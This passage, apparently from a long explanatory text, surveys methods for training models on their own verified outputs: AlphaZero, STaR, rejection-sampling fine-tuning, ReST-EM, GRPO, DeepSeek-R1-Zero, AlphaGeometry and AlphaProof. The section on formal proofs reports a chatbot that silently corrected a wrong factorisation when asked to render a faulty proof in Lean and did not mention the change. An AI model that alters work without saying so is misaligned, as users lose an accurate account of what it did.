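Silver and colleagues also trained a network with the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted them more accurately than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting from random play. After 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, reached a rating of 5,185 on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75 per cent of games. Without search, its network reached only 3,055, far below its teacher,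 which was the same network with search. That rating was still close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, which used search and had beaten the European champion two years earlier.

AlphaZero applied almost the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) report in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that it overtook Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, after four hours of training. In a 100-game match, it won 28 games and drew the rest. During those four hours, 5,000 specialised chips played the games while 64 chips of a newer generation trained the networks, so most of the hardware went into producing the data.

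This is harder to do with language. Nearly every game of Go has a winner, even between beginners, so self-play gives useful feedback from the start, and the opponent improves at the same rate as the player. A hard mathematics problem has no such opponent. If all 16 attempts fail, a yes-or-no verifier can't show whether any was nearly right. Many questions also concern the world outside the text. A model can search for a proof as AlphaZero searches for a move, but it can't find out whether a new drug causes headaches by searching through its own sentences.

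### A little correct data

The filter's main weakness is questions that the teacher never gets right. Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025) proved in *Escaping Collapse* that, under certain assumptions, very little outside help is enough to overcome this weakness.

In their procedure, the current model writes k answers to every training question, and a check keeps the right ones. Questions with no right answer go to an outside source, such as human workers, whose answers are right for at least a fraction β of the questions. Nobody marks which of the outside answers are right, so the wrong ones enter the training data too. Each round's outside answers have a total weight of α, compared with a weight of 1 for each answer from the model that passes the check. The next model trains on everything collected so far. Amin and colleagues prove that the final model answers correctly with probability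 at least 1 − ε, averaged over the training questions, if the number of rounds T satisfies

T ≥ log(2/ε)/β + 2α/(βε) + 1

and k is at least (2 log T + log N)/β, where N is the number of questions. The guarantee itself holds with probability at least 1 − 1/T.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 questions, only 10 per cent of the outside answers are right, and the goal is 95 per cent accuracy. With α set to 0.05, the theorem requires 58 rounds with 151 attempts per question in each round. Accuracy rises because the outside source gets at least a tenth of the remaining questions right each time. The model learns to produce those answers some of the time, the check finds and keeps them, and fewer questions remain unsolved. The same total weight α is then divided among fewer questions, so a right answer that arrives late can outweigh the wrong ones that came before it.

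Both α and β must be above zero. Otherwise, a model that starts by getting every question wrong could never find a right answer, as in the case of p = 0. The theorem also assumes that the check is always correct and that the model can fit its training data exactly, including examples with very little weight. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that this last assumption is idealised.

The assumption about β is also demanding, because the outside source has to get a tenth of the remaining questions right in every round, even when only the hardest are left. Amin and colleagues expect that people working alone would answer the easy questions first and then do much worse. They suggest that an improving model could help, since people could correct its near misses instead of starting from scratch. They also note that if the developer could check the outside answers directly, it could keep sending back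 the failures until nearly every question had a right answer. That would take about as many rounds as their procedure. The comparison shows how limited the guarantee is, since the theorem covers accuracy on the training questions but not whether the model can answer any others.

The researchers trained Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, for five rounds on 7,000 school-level mathematics problems, then tested it on problems it had not seen. The original model solved 21.9 per cent of these. Training on its own unchecked answers reduced this to 15.3 per cent, while training only on answers that passed the check raised it to 37.1 per cent. One round of training on solutions written by people gave about the same result (36.9 per cent). The full procedure reached 44.6 per cent.

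The "outside source" in these experiments was the original Gemma model. The researchers gave it 56,000 attempts per round to divide among the problems that the current model had failed, so each problem got more attempts as fewer remained. They used the answer key to select its correct solutions, and included a wrong solution for any problem it had not solved. Apart from the answer key, the additional gain therefore came from using computation on the hardest problems. When the researchers used the same amount of computation on randomly chosen problems, the score was 42.0 per cent, so the choice of problems accounts for only a small part of the improvement.

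Results on the training problems can be roughly compared with the filtering formula. The teacher, which was the original model, solved 21.0 per cent of the problems with one attempt and 62.6 per cent with at least one of eight. After five rounds of training on checked answers alone, the student solved 49.7 per cent with one attempt, closing about two thirds of the gap between the teacher's two scores.

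On a set of short programming tasks with only 374 training problems, training on checked answers raised the one-attempt success rate on those problems from 22.7 to 62.6 per cent. The share solved at least once in 32 attempts barely changed, from 69.8 to 69.0 per cent. The student had become much more reliable on problems the original model could sometimes solve, but it could not solve more problems overall. The full procedure, which adds extra attempts at the failed problems, raised the share solved within 32 attempts to 84 per cent. On new programming tasks, however, the model trained with the full procedure scored 32.8 per cent and the one trained with the filter alone scored 32.0, a difference too small to show that the extra solutions had taught the model anything general.

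## Keeping only the reasoning that reaches a right answer

Many collections of problems come with answers but no working. A developer who wants a model to reason step by step can pay people to write the working, which is expensive, or let the model write its own and keep whatever ends in the right answer. *STaR* (short for "Self-Taught Reasoner"; Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) repeats the second option in a cycle, an early form of expert iteration for language models. It starts with a pre-trained model, a set of problems with known answers, and about ten examples of worked reasoning.

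1. The model reads the worked examples and attempts every problem once, writing its reasoning before its answer.
2. A program compares each answer with the known one and discards the reasoning behind wrong answers.
3. For each problem the model got wrong, the program adds the right answer to the question as a hint, and the model tries to write reasoning that leads to it. Zelikman and colleagues call this rationalization. If the attempt ends in the right answer, it joins the training set without the hint, as if the model had needed no help.
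4. The developer trains the original model, not the latest version, on the reasoning from steps 2 and 3. Starting afresh limits overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones.
5. The new model attempts all the problems again, and the cycle repeats until the scores stop rising.

Step 3 includes a hint because filtering leaves no training examples from problems that the model always fails. Working backwards from an answer is often easier than finding it, so the model can produce usable reasoning for problems that would otherwise never enter the training set.

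Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. Their simplest task was adding two numbers of up to five digits. After 16 rounds the model got 89.5 per cent of the sums right, compared with 76.3 per cent for a GPT-J trained on 10,000 sums with answers but no working. The original model solved fewer than 1 per cent of two-digit sums, even with worked examples to follow. One round with hints raised this to 32 per cent. Without hints, the model did poorly on longer sums until it had mastered those one digit shorter.

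On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, GPT-J scored 36.6 per cent with worked examples in its input and 60.0 per cent after training directly on the answers. STaR raised the score to 68.8 per cent without hints and 72.5 per cent with them. GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger, had scored 73.0 per cent after training on the answers. But GPT-3 answered without writing any reasoning, so the near tie partly reflects the benefit of reasoning first. The researchers also ran STaR until its scores levelled off and reported the best one, which is probably slightly too high as an estimate of its accuracy.

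The gains were smaller on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Training on the answers alone gave 5.8 per cent accuracy, while STaR gave 10.1 per cent without hints and 10.7 per cent with them. GPT-J could produce passing solutions to only about 29 per cent of the training problems. GPT-2, an older and weaker model, could not begin improving this way even on arithmetic.

GPT-J was its own teacher here, so beating the teacher was an easy standard to meet. The comparison with direct training is more informative. Both versions learned from the same kind of answer key, and the one that also trained on its own checked reasoning did better on all three tasks.

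### Right answers from bad reasoning

STaR checks only the final answer. In one example from Zelikman and colleagues, the question was where a small dog is likely to be barking after a squirrel has run home. The model wrote that squirrels are not small dogs and answered "tree". That answer is right, so the reasoning passed. In another example, the model was given the hint that the answer was "train station". It wrote that people wait for flights at airports, but still answered "train station".

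How often unsound reasoning passes the check depends on how easy the answer is to guess. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 30 per cent of questions and otherwise picks an answer at random. With five options, lucky guesses make up another 14 per cent of its attempts (0.7 × 0.2), so about a third of the reasoning that passes is unsound. With two options, the share is more than half. If the answer is a whole number from 1 to 1,000, it falls to about 0.2 per cent. *Self-Explore* (2024) relies on this effect when it treats a right numerical answer as strong evidence of error-free reasoning.

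Bad reasoning can be a faulty method rather than a random guess. Someone who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is correct, so a filter that checks only the answer would keep that method in the training set. The filter can still improve reasoning on average if sound methods reach right answers more often than unsound ones. Zelikman and colleagues found some evidence of this when they asked 20 crowd workers to rank explanations for 50 questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after STaR. The workers were 30 per cent more likely to prefer the explanation written after STaR, though 50 questions is a small sample.

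A developer could require sound reasoning throughout, but fewer solutions would pass. If one attempt in 1,000 reaches the right answer and only a tenth of those are rigorous, the developer needs ten times as many attempts for each accepted solution. On very hard problems, checking just the final answer may be the only way to get enough solutions to train on.

### More attempts at each problem

STaR made one attempt at each problem without a hint. Zelikman and colleagues tried sampling at higher temperatures to find more solutions, but the resulting models were worse, because more of the right answers came from bad reasoning. Other researchers had more success with repeated sampling.

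In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) studied a method they called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. They first trained several of Meta's LLaMA models on human-written solutions to GSM8K, then had each model write 100 solutions to every training problem. A program removed solutions with a wrong answer or a wrong calculation in the working, and kept one of the remaining solutions for each distinct list of equations. They added these to the human-written solutions and trained the original LLaMA models on the combined set.

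This raised the accuracy of the smallest model, with 7 billion weights, from 35.9 to 41.7 per cent. The other models with up to 13 billion weights also gained about 5 or 6 points. The largest, with 33 billion, gained nothing (54.6 per cent before and 54.5 after). It produced more correct solutions than the others, about 89 out of 100, but on average only 2.8 per problem were distinct, compared with 5.3 for the smallest model. More attempts also brought diminishing returns. Doubling them from 50 to 100 raised the smallest model's average only from 3.9 distinct solutions to 5.3.

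Pooling the checked solutions of four smaller models worked better. The best of the four had scored 50.0 per cent, and the same base model scored 55.4 per cent after training on the pool. The student thus beat all of its teachers when each had one attempt per problem. But the best teacher could reach 61.7 per cent by taking a majority vote over 100 attempts, so the student had gained only part of what the teachers could do with more computation. The pool also improved the 33-billion-weight model, which was already better than all four teachers and had gained nothing from its own solutions.

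Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, tried repeated rounds on larger models and harder problems. In their method, ReST-EM, Google's PaLM 2 models made 32 attempts at each of 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, or 64 attempts at each of 2,342 introductory programming tasks from the APPS dataset. The researchers kept solutions that matched the answer key or passed the test cases, up to ten per problem so that easy problems would not dominate, and retrained the original model in every round. They left out STaR's hints because in early experiments these had produced many more right answers with wrong reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues had rejected extra sampling for the same reason. The two groups may have reached different conclusions because PaLM 2 was much more capable than GPT-J and probably reached right answers by luck less often.

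The larger PaLM 2 model gained 6.3 points on MATH and 6.4 on APPS, slightly more than the smaller ones. Most of the gain came in the first round. On MATH, the larger model scored 41.0 per cent after the second round and 41.9 after the third. On APPS, scores fell in the second round. Accuracy on the training problems rose steadily for both, so Singh and colleagues suspected overfitting, which they thought was worse on APPS because it had fewer problems. Extra rounds helped more than extra data on MATH, where a single round with three times as many solutions reached only 40.3 per cent. After three rounds, the student still scored slightly below the original model's majority vote over 64 attempts, which reached 44.0 per cent.

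Singh and colleagues also compared the model's solutions with human ones as training data. Using about 5,000 MATH problems that the model had solved, they trained one copy on a human solution to each problem and another on a model-written one. The second copy did better. The researchers suggest that the model's solutions were easier to learn from because they were closer to what it would naturally write. People had still written the problems and answers, and the method needs a new set of both for each new kind of task. The improvement extended beyond final answers. When the researchers marked the larger model's work on a Hungarian school-leaving exam by hand, using the examiners' scheme, it beat every model in the comparison except GPT-4.

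In these experiments it can be hard to tell whether later rounds help because the model has improved or because the training set has grown. *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (Costello, Guo and colleagues, 2025) kept the training set the same size by using 2,000 new solutions in each round, with at most one per problem, and discarding the old ones. Gemma 2 2B, the small Google model from the previous section, improved from 41.9 to 52.5 per cent on GSM8K in the first round, and then to 56.0, 56.9 and 57.6. The share of problems it solved at least once in 20 attempts rose from 76.0 to 83.0 per cent in the first round and then hardly changed, so the later rounds mainly made it more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. Part of the first-round gain may have come from learning the expected format, because the test counted an answer as right only if its formatting matched the key exactly.

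All these gains are small enough for chance to matter. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) ran rejection-sampling fine-tuning twice with different random seeds, which determine a program's random choices. Accuracy on easy and medium problems was 60.1 per cent in one run and 55.7 in the other, and on hard problems it was 42.9 and 37.0. Both runs scored far above the starting model, so the method worked, but a gain of 5 or 6 points from a single run is about as large as the difference between these two runs. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they could not afford to repeat their experiments to measure this variation.

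### From filtering to reinforcement learning

Filtering discards the wrong attempts, though they also contain information. V-STaR, a successor to STaR, uses both right and wrong solutions to train a second model to pick out good answers. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that this improves accuracy by 4 to 17 per cent on common mathematics and programming tests.

Filtering is close to RLVR. Zelikman and colleagues point out that STaR approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training makes the rewarded attempts more probable and ignores the rest. RLVR as developers now practise it also gives wrong attempts a negative weight, and it takes its attempts from the latest version of the model, whereas STaR and ReST-EM collect a whole training set before each update.

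The most influential way of setting the weights, which the first section worked through for a group of four attempts, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper by researchers at DeepSeek. If the G answers in a group receive rewards r<sub>1</sub> to r<sub>G</sub>, the weight of answer i, which the researchers call its advantage, is

A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − mean(r<sub>1</sub>, …, r<sub>G</sub>)) / std(r<sub>1</sub>, …, r<sub>G</sub>),

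where std is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. If a share p of the group is right, each right answer gets √((1 − p)/p) and each wrong one gets −√(p/(1 − p)). When one answer in four is right, its advantage is 1.73. When only one in 64 is right, its advantage is 7.9, while each failure has −0.13. A rare success therefore has a large effect on the model, whereas simple filtering would give it the same weight as any other right answer.

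To keep each update to the model small, the method stops rewarding a change once a token's probability has moved beyond a set ratio of its old value, and it penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference version. An older method, PPO, also needed a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict rewards. Using the group average instead saves a great deal of memory.

Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so training makes a bad step in a successful attempt more probable and a sound step in a failed attempt less probable. The researchers also tried scoring each step separately, which addresses this problem but needs a model to judge the steps.

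They tested the update on a model with 7 billion weights that had already trained on worked solutions. Its accuracy rose from 82.9 to 88.2 per cent on GSM8K and from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent on MATH after training on about 144,000 questions, with 64 answers to each. The rewards came from another neural network that had learned to predict which solutions were good, so this was not yet RLVR.

DeepSeek replaced that network in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, released in January 2025, with fixed rules that checked whether the final answer was right and whether the output followed the required format. It applied the update directly to a pre-trained model, without first training it on worked solutions. DeepSeek reported that accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. The model also learned to write much longer reasoning, in which it checked its work and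 tried other approaches.

R1-Zero became a landmark because it needed so little guidance. STaR started from worked examples and Yuan and colleagues from thousands of human solutions, while R1-Zero had only verdicts on its answers and whatever it had absorbed in pre-training, which includes a great deal of human reasoning. Its output was often hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek began training R1 itself on a small set of readable examples. Researchers disagree about whether such training creates new ability or makes existing ability more dependable, and the answer depends on how they measure "exceeding the teacher".

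By 2026, developers were combining reinforcement learning with distillation between their own models. Lambert names DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash as models trained by on-policy distillation from several specialist teachers. The teachers give feedback on every token, which is much more detailed than a single pass-or-fail result at the end.

The company Cursor trained its programming model Composer 2.5 with the self-distillation described in the first section, where the teacher is the same model with a hint. A judge looks for common bugs in the model's attempts and inserts the hints. STaR used similar hints but checked the result against an answer key. Cursor's method depends heavily on the judge, and if the judge is a language model, its verdict may not be as independent as an answer key.

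### Reasoning models as teachers of their successors

In early 2025, some observers argued that a reasoning model such as OpenAI's o1 was worth more to its developer as a source of training data than as a product. Such a model may write thousands of words, including several dead ends, before it reaches a right answer. The developer can cut the dead ends and train the next model on what remains. That model finds the solution quickly and can search longer on harder problems. The developer can then train another model on those solutions.

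AlphaZero worked in much the same way, with a network learning to pick immediately the moves that a slow search had found. The comparison also suggests why a developer would keep training new models instead of giving an old one more time to think. Longer searches bring diminishing returns if the model guiding them stays the same, while a better model makes every later search more effective. On this view, a developer might even keep its strongest model private and sell a cheaper student.

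The cycle's weak point is its need for a reliable way to check answers. A developer can check the answer to a competition problem but has no comparable check for a summary of a book. The cycle should therefore improve models fastest in mathematics and programming, and its effect on other work depends on how well those skills transfer.

Laboratories have confirmed parts of this account. Lambert's examples show that developers train specialist models partly to teach a later one. Costello and colleagues report that Meta used data from its largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion weights, to improve the versions with 8 and 70 billion. When Meta trained the largest model on its own unfiltered output, the model got worse, and Meta then added filtering. These cases support the claim that strong models produce useful data for other models. They do not establish that OpenAI trained o3 on o1's solutions,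 as the original argument supposed, or that any company runs its best reasoning model mainly to produce training data.

### Filtering a stronger model's solutions

Checking solutions is often combined with copying a teacher. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) describes a version in which a strong teacher such as GPT-4 writes perhaps ten solutions to each problem, and a program discards those whose answers do not match the key. The remaining solutions have verified answers, but their methods are the teacher's, and a student trained on them may improve a great deal without coming near the teacher's level.

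The small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 belong to this mixed case. DeepSeek sampled several R1 solutions to each reasoning problem, kept the correct ones, and trained open models from other companies on them and some general material. It also trained one of those open models, with 32 billion weights, by extensive reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, which a verifier checked. That version scored 47.0 per cent on AIME 2024, while the version trained on solutions from R1, a much stronger model, scored 72.6 per cent.

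The results are less clear when the teacher and student are more alike. Singh and colleagues found that the smaller PaLM 2 model learned more from the larger model's checked solutions than from its own, probably because the larger model had solved more of the training problems. Costello and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B on its own solutions and on those of Gemma 2 9B. With 2,000 training examples, it scored 54.0 per cent using the larger model's solutions and 52.5 using its own. With 4,000, it scored 53.1 using the larger model's solutions and 54.8 using its own. A better teacher adds little when the student can already solve most of the problems in a few attempts.

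It is harder to see how much the check itself contributes. The OpenThoughts 3 team built its open reasoning dataset from 1.2 million prompts and a strong teacher's reasoning. They tried several ways of filtering the answers and reported no significant improvement from any of them.

Chan, Pu and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Cost and Effectiveness of Synthetic Data Generation Strategies for LLMs*, tested whether filtering out wrong examples improves training. They used Llama 2 7B as the student and the much stronger Llama 3.1 70B as the teacher on Spider, a task in which a model turns an English question into a database query. One comparison trained the student on the same number of examples with and without checking. In the other, the researchers generated up to 100,000 examples and removed the wrong ones, which left a smaller training set. Neither comparison showed a significant gain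 from checking, and generating more examples helped much more.

Chan and colleagues offer two explanations. A student may learn from a strong teacher's wrong answers, and they cite earlier work in which Llama 2 improved after training on incorrect solutions by GPT-3.5. If a database query has one wrong column name, for example, the rest may be worth copying. Filtering may also make the data less varied. It removed about 10 per cent of the instructions, presumably among the hardest, because the teacher had no correct answer for them.

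The filtering formula from the previous section adds a simpler reason. For a teacher with a 20 per cent success rate, the filter made correct solutions five times as common. For a teacher with a 90 per cent success rate, it makes them only 1.11 times as common (1/0.9), so the student trains on almost the same data as it would without the filter.

The teacher's mistakes also did not hold back the students in this study, because even the best students scored below the teacher. On Spider, the teacher scored 77.3 per cent on the test questions, and the best student, trained on 100,000 unchecked examples, scored 74.1. The gap was much wider on GSM8K, where the teacher scored 94.6 per cent and the best student 68.2. Removing the teacher's errors raises the score that a perfect copy of the teacher could reach, but this helps little when the student has not yet matched the teacher's original score.

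The experiments by Amin and colleagues in the previous section had the opposite conditions. The teacher was the original version of the student, and it solved only about a fifth of the training problems. Training on unchecked answers lowered the student's score on new problems from 21.9 to 15.3 per cent, while training on checked answers raised it to 37.1 per cent. A filter can therefore be essential to a company whose model already leads the field, even though it can be nearly useless to one catching up by copying a better model. The leading company has no stronger teacher, and it most needs training data for problems its own model usually gets wrong.

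## Training on machine-checked proofs: AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof

STaR checked only final answers against an answer key, so it trained on some bad reasoning that happened to reach the right answer. A proof checker such as Lean checks the reasoning itself.

In Lean, a proof is a piece of data that encodes the whole argument from the axioms to the conclusion. People rarely write this data directly. Instead, they give commands called tactics, such as one that splits "P and Q" into two separate goals, and Lean assembles the proof from them. Lean's core program, the kernel, then checks the finished proof against the rules of logic, so a faulty tactic can't make Lean accept a false theorem. Lean also has a placeholder, "sorry", for missing steps. A proof is complete only if it contains no placeholder and assumes no extra axioms.

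The kernel cannot check that a formal statement means what its author intended. For example, Lean would accept a proof that every even prime greater than 2 is divisible by 7. No such prime exists, so the statement is true but useless. A careless translation can also make a true statement false. Subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and the rule (a − b) + b = a fails when a is 2 and b is 3.

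A formal proof also doesn't guarantee that a proof in ordinary language is right, even if a program translated one into the other. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a faulty proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original equals 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. This proved the theorem, but the written proof was still wrong. The mismatch matters to mathematicians who want to read the proof, but it doesn't harm a student model that trains only on the formal version.

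### How AlphaGeometry made its own theorems

Olympiad geometry is hard to express in Lean, and few formal proofs of it exist. Trinh, Wu and colleagues therefore used a narrower formal language in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (2024). This language can express about three quarters of the relevant geometry problems set at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) since 2000. Their system, AlphaGeometry, learned from theorems that a program generated in this language.

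The program draws a random figure, adding one object at a time so that the figure's conditions never contradict each other. A symbolic deduction engine, which has no learned parts, then works out what follows from those conditions. It alternates between applying geometric rules and doing algebra on angles, ratios and lengths until it finds nothing new.

In one of the examples from Trinh and colleagues, the engine concludes that a line AH is perpendicular to BC. A version of it goes like this:

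1. The program draws a triangle ABC and adds the point H for which BH is perpendicular to AC and CH is perpendicular to AB. It then adds D, where the line BH meets AC, and E, where the line CH meets AB. It also adds M, the midpoint of AB.
2. The engine starts deducing. BDC and BEC are right angles, so B, C, D and E lie on one circle. ADH and AEH are right angles too, so A, D, H and E lie on another. Comparing angles in the two circles shows that angle HAC equals angle CBD. In the right-angled triangle BDC, angle CBD and the angle at C add up to 90 degrees. Angle HAC and the angle at C therefore also add up to 90 degrees, which makes AH perpendicular to BC.
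3. The program traces this conclusion back through the deductions to find the premises it needed. The proof used D and E but never M, so the program drops M.
4. The statement of the theorem mentions only A, B, C and H, and H can be defined without D or E. The program moves D and E out of the premises and into the proof.

The resulting problem is to prove that AH is perpendicular to BC, given a triangle ABC and a point H with BH perpendicular to AC and CH perpendicular to AB. This is the classical theorem that the three altitudes of a triangle meet at a point. The solution begins by constructing the extra points D and E. Before storing an example, the program also reruns the engine without some or all of the extra points and discards any the proof doesn't need.

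D and E are auxiliary constructions, which a solver has to think of because the problem doesn't mention them. There are infinitely many possible constructions, and the engine never adds any itself. The training data can teach a model to add them because the program puts the helpful points in the figure before it finds what they help to prove, then leaves them out of the problem statement. Similarly, someone can set the factorisation of 8,633 as a puzzle by first multiplying 89 by 97, which is easier than finding the factors.

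A symbolic engine, rather than a teacher model, generated AlphaGeometry's training data. People wrote the engine's rules and the list of permitted constructions, but the training used no human proofs or problems. The engine derives only what follows from the premises, so no verifier had to filter out wrong proofs. The engine is the closest thing the student model had to a teacher, and the student learned from the engine's output to propose auxiliary constructions, which the engine cannot do.

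Trinh and colleagues sampled nearly a billion sets of premises. The program ran on 100,000 processors for 72 hours and produced roughly 500 million proofs. Removing duplicates left 100 million, of which 9 million used auxiliary constructions. The longest proof had 247 steps. The researchers trained a small language model, with 151 million weights, on all 100 million proofs and then on only the 9 million with auxiliary constructions.

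To solve a new problem, the engine first deduces everything it can. If it doesn't reach the goal, the language model proposes an extra point, the engine tries again with that point added to the figure, and the two keep alternating. The system keeps up to 512 alternative sets of constructions at a time and adds at most 16 constructions to each.

### What the language model contributed

The test consisted of 30 IMO problems, none of which had appeared in the synthetic data. AlphaGeometry, which pairs the engine with a small model trained only on invented theorems, solved 25, close to the average for an IMO gold medallist. The engine alone solved 14. It solved 18 with construction rules written by human experts, and 15 with suggestions from GPT-4, a far larger model trained on human text.

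Trinh and colleagues also removed parts of the system to measure how much each contributed. Without the initial training on all 100 million proofs, AlphaGeometry solved 21 problems, so learning what the engine can deduce seems to help the model choose useful points. Without the further training on auxiliary constructions, it solved 23. It also solved 21 when trained on a fifth of the data, and the same number when it kept 8 alternatives during the search instead of 512. On an easier set of 231 problems, the full system solved 98.7 per cent, compared with 92.2 per cent for the engine with the experts' rules.

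Later work has cast doubt on how much the learning contributed. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) revisited an algebraic method that predates modern language models. Trinh and colleagues had reported that it solved 10 of the 30 problems. Sinha and colleagues built a purely symbolic system around it that solved 21, and combining the method with AlphaGeometry solved 27.

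*Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) reports that a system adding auxiliary points at random solved 25 of the 30 problems, as many as AlphaGeometry, and that one choosing them by fixed rules solved 28. Differences in the engine or the number of attempts may explain part of the random system's score, so the result doesn't prove that AlphaGeometry's model was no better than chance. But because random points did equally well, AlphaGeometry's score on these problems is poor evidence of what its model learned.

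Translation into the formal language also changed at least one problem. AlphaGeometry's solution to a 2004 IMO problem showed that one of the conditions was unnecessary, and Trinh and colleagues present this as the discovery of a more general theorem. But the original problem required a proof that a certain point lies between B and C, while the translated version required only a proof that it lies on the line through them, which is all the general theorem guarantees.

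AlphaGeometry2 followed within about a year. Chervonyi, Le and Luong (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, report that it solved 84 per cent of all IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 54 per cent for AlphaGeometry, putting it above the average gold medallist. They extended the formal language to express 88 per cent of the problems instead of 66, and improved the engine, the synthetic data, the search and the language model. Among expressible problems, the success rate rose from about 82 to 95 per cent. If the newly expressible problems were no harder than the rest, the wider language by itself would account for about 18 of the 30 percentage points gained.

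### AlphaProof

AlphaGeometry's method needs an engine that can quickly deduce nearly everything that follows from a set of premises, and most areas of mathematics have no such engine. AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, works in Lean and learns by trial and error, much as AlphaZero learned chess. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*.

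AlphaProof's network has 3 billion weights. Given the current state of a proof, it suggests tactics to try next and estimates how many steps remain. A tree search uses both outputs to choose which tactics to explore, and Lean carries out each tactic and returns the new state. Each tactic subtracts one point from the score, so shorter proofs score better. If a tactic splits the goal into parts, only the longest part counts, which encourages the system to divide problems evenly. For example, two parts that take 3 and 7 steps count as 7 steps.

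Unlike AlphaGeometry, AlphaProof began with a large amount of human-written material. The researchers first trained the network on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then on roughly 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib, Lean's main library. In this second stage the network only imitated the proofs, which taught it Lean and let it prove some theorems, so reinforcement learning had successes to start from.

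AlphaProof needed many different problems to practise on, and people had formalised far too few in Lean. The researchers therefore trained a version of Gemini, Google's language model, to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean. It turned about a million problems into around 80 million formal statements. Many translations were presumably unfaithful, but this mattered little because AlphaProof tried to disprove statements as well as prove them, and Lean checked the result either way. For example, if a problem asks for a proof that n² + n is always even and the translation mistakenly says "odd", AlphaProof can still learn from disproving the false statement with n = 1.

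The main phase of reinforcement learning took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's specialised AI chip), equivalent to 4,000 chips running for 20 days. By the end, AlphaProof had proved or disproved most of the 80 million statements and had improved steadily on test problems that Hubert and colleagues had kept out of training. Like AlphaZero, it also needed less search as its network improved. The final version solved about 30 per cent of past IMO problems with only 300 simulations each, a level that earlier versions could not reach even with vastly more search.

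The researchers could then spend more computation on each test problem by searching for longer with the same network or by training the network further on that problem. In the second method, a language model writes many variants of the problem, such as special cases and generalisations. AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove them, and trains on the proofs and disproofs it finds. If the problem is a claim about all whole numbers, a variant might restrict it to primes or ask for a weaker bound. The variants include easier problems similar to one the network always fails, and training on them may raise its chance of solving the original from almost zero to high enough that a search is worthwhile.

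The table shows the percentage of problems solved in three sets that experts formalised by hand. miniF2F contains school competition problems, formal-imo contains past IMO problems other than geometry, and the last set comes from the Putnam, an American competition for undergraduates. The bottom two rows show open provers from other developers.

| System | Computation per problem | miniF2F | formal-imo | Putnam |
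|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof, search only | 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3 | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| AlphaProof, search only | 12 TPU-hours | 97.7 | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| AlphaProof, training on variants | 50 TPU-days | 97.5 | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| AlphaProof, training on variants | 500 TPU-days | 99.6 | 58.3 | 56.1 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | not stated | 88.9 | not stated | 5.3 |
| Kimina-Prover Preview | not stated | 80.7 | not stated | 1.6 |

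Searching 360 times longer added about 10 points on the IMO problems. Training on variants added up to 15 more but used 1,000 times as much computation as the longer search, so the table cannot show which method is more efficient. At 500 TPU-days per problem, training on variants for 160 problems would use as much computation as the entire main phase of training. With this method, AlphaProof solved 75.7 per cent of the IMO problems in number theory and 72.6 per cent in algebra, but only 20.3 per cent in combinatorics.

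Google DeepMind tried the system on the 2024 IMO as soon as the problems came out. Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Some of them asked for an answer as well as a proof ("find all functions such that…"), so Gemini generated hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones. AlphaProof then proved three of the five problems, after training for two to three days on variants of each. One was the hardest problem, which only five human contestants solved. AlphaGeometry2 solved the geometry problem, but the system solved neither combinatorics problem. The total was 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score and one point short of gold. AlphaProof had much more time than human contestants, who have two sessions of four and a half hours.

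AlphaProof is better evidence than AlphaGeometry that a model can learn from its own checked output. Its teacher at each stage was its own network combined with a search, and after the Mathlib stage that search produced its new proofs. The problems still came from humans, and Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that all the problems draw on a fixed library of familiar concepts. Research mathematics also requires inventing new concepts, which AlphaProof wasn't trained to do.

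### Search that leaves the model unchanged

Longer search and training on variants both rely on Lean to check proofs, but only training changes the network's weights. Two other Google DeepMind systems, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, use search alone. In both, a language model writes a program, an evaluator runs and scores it, and the best programs go into the model's next prompt as examples to improve on.

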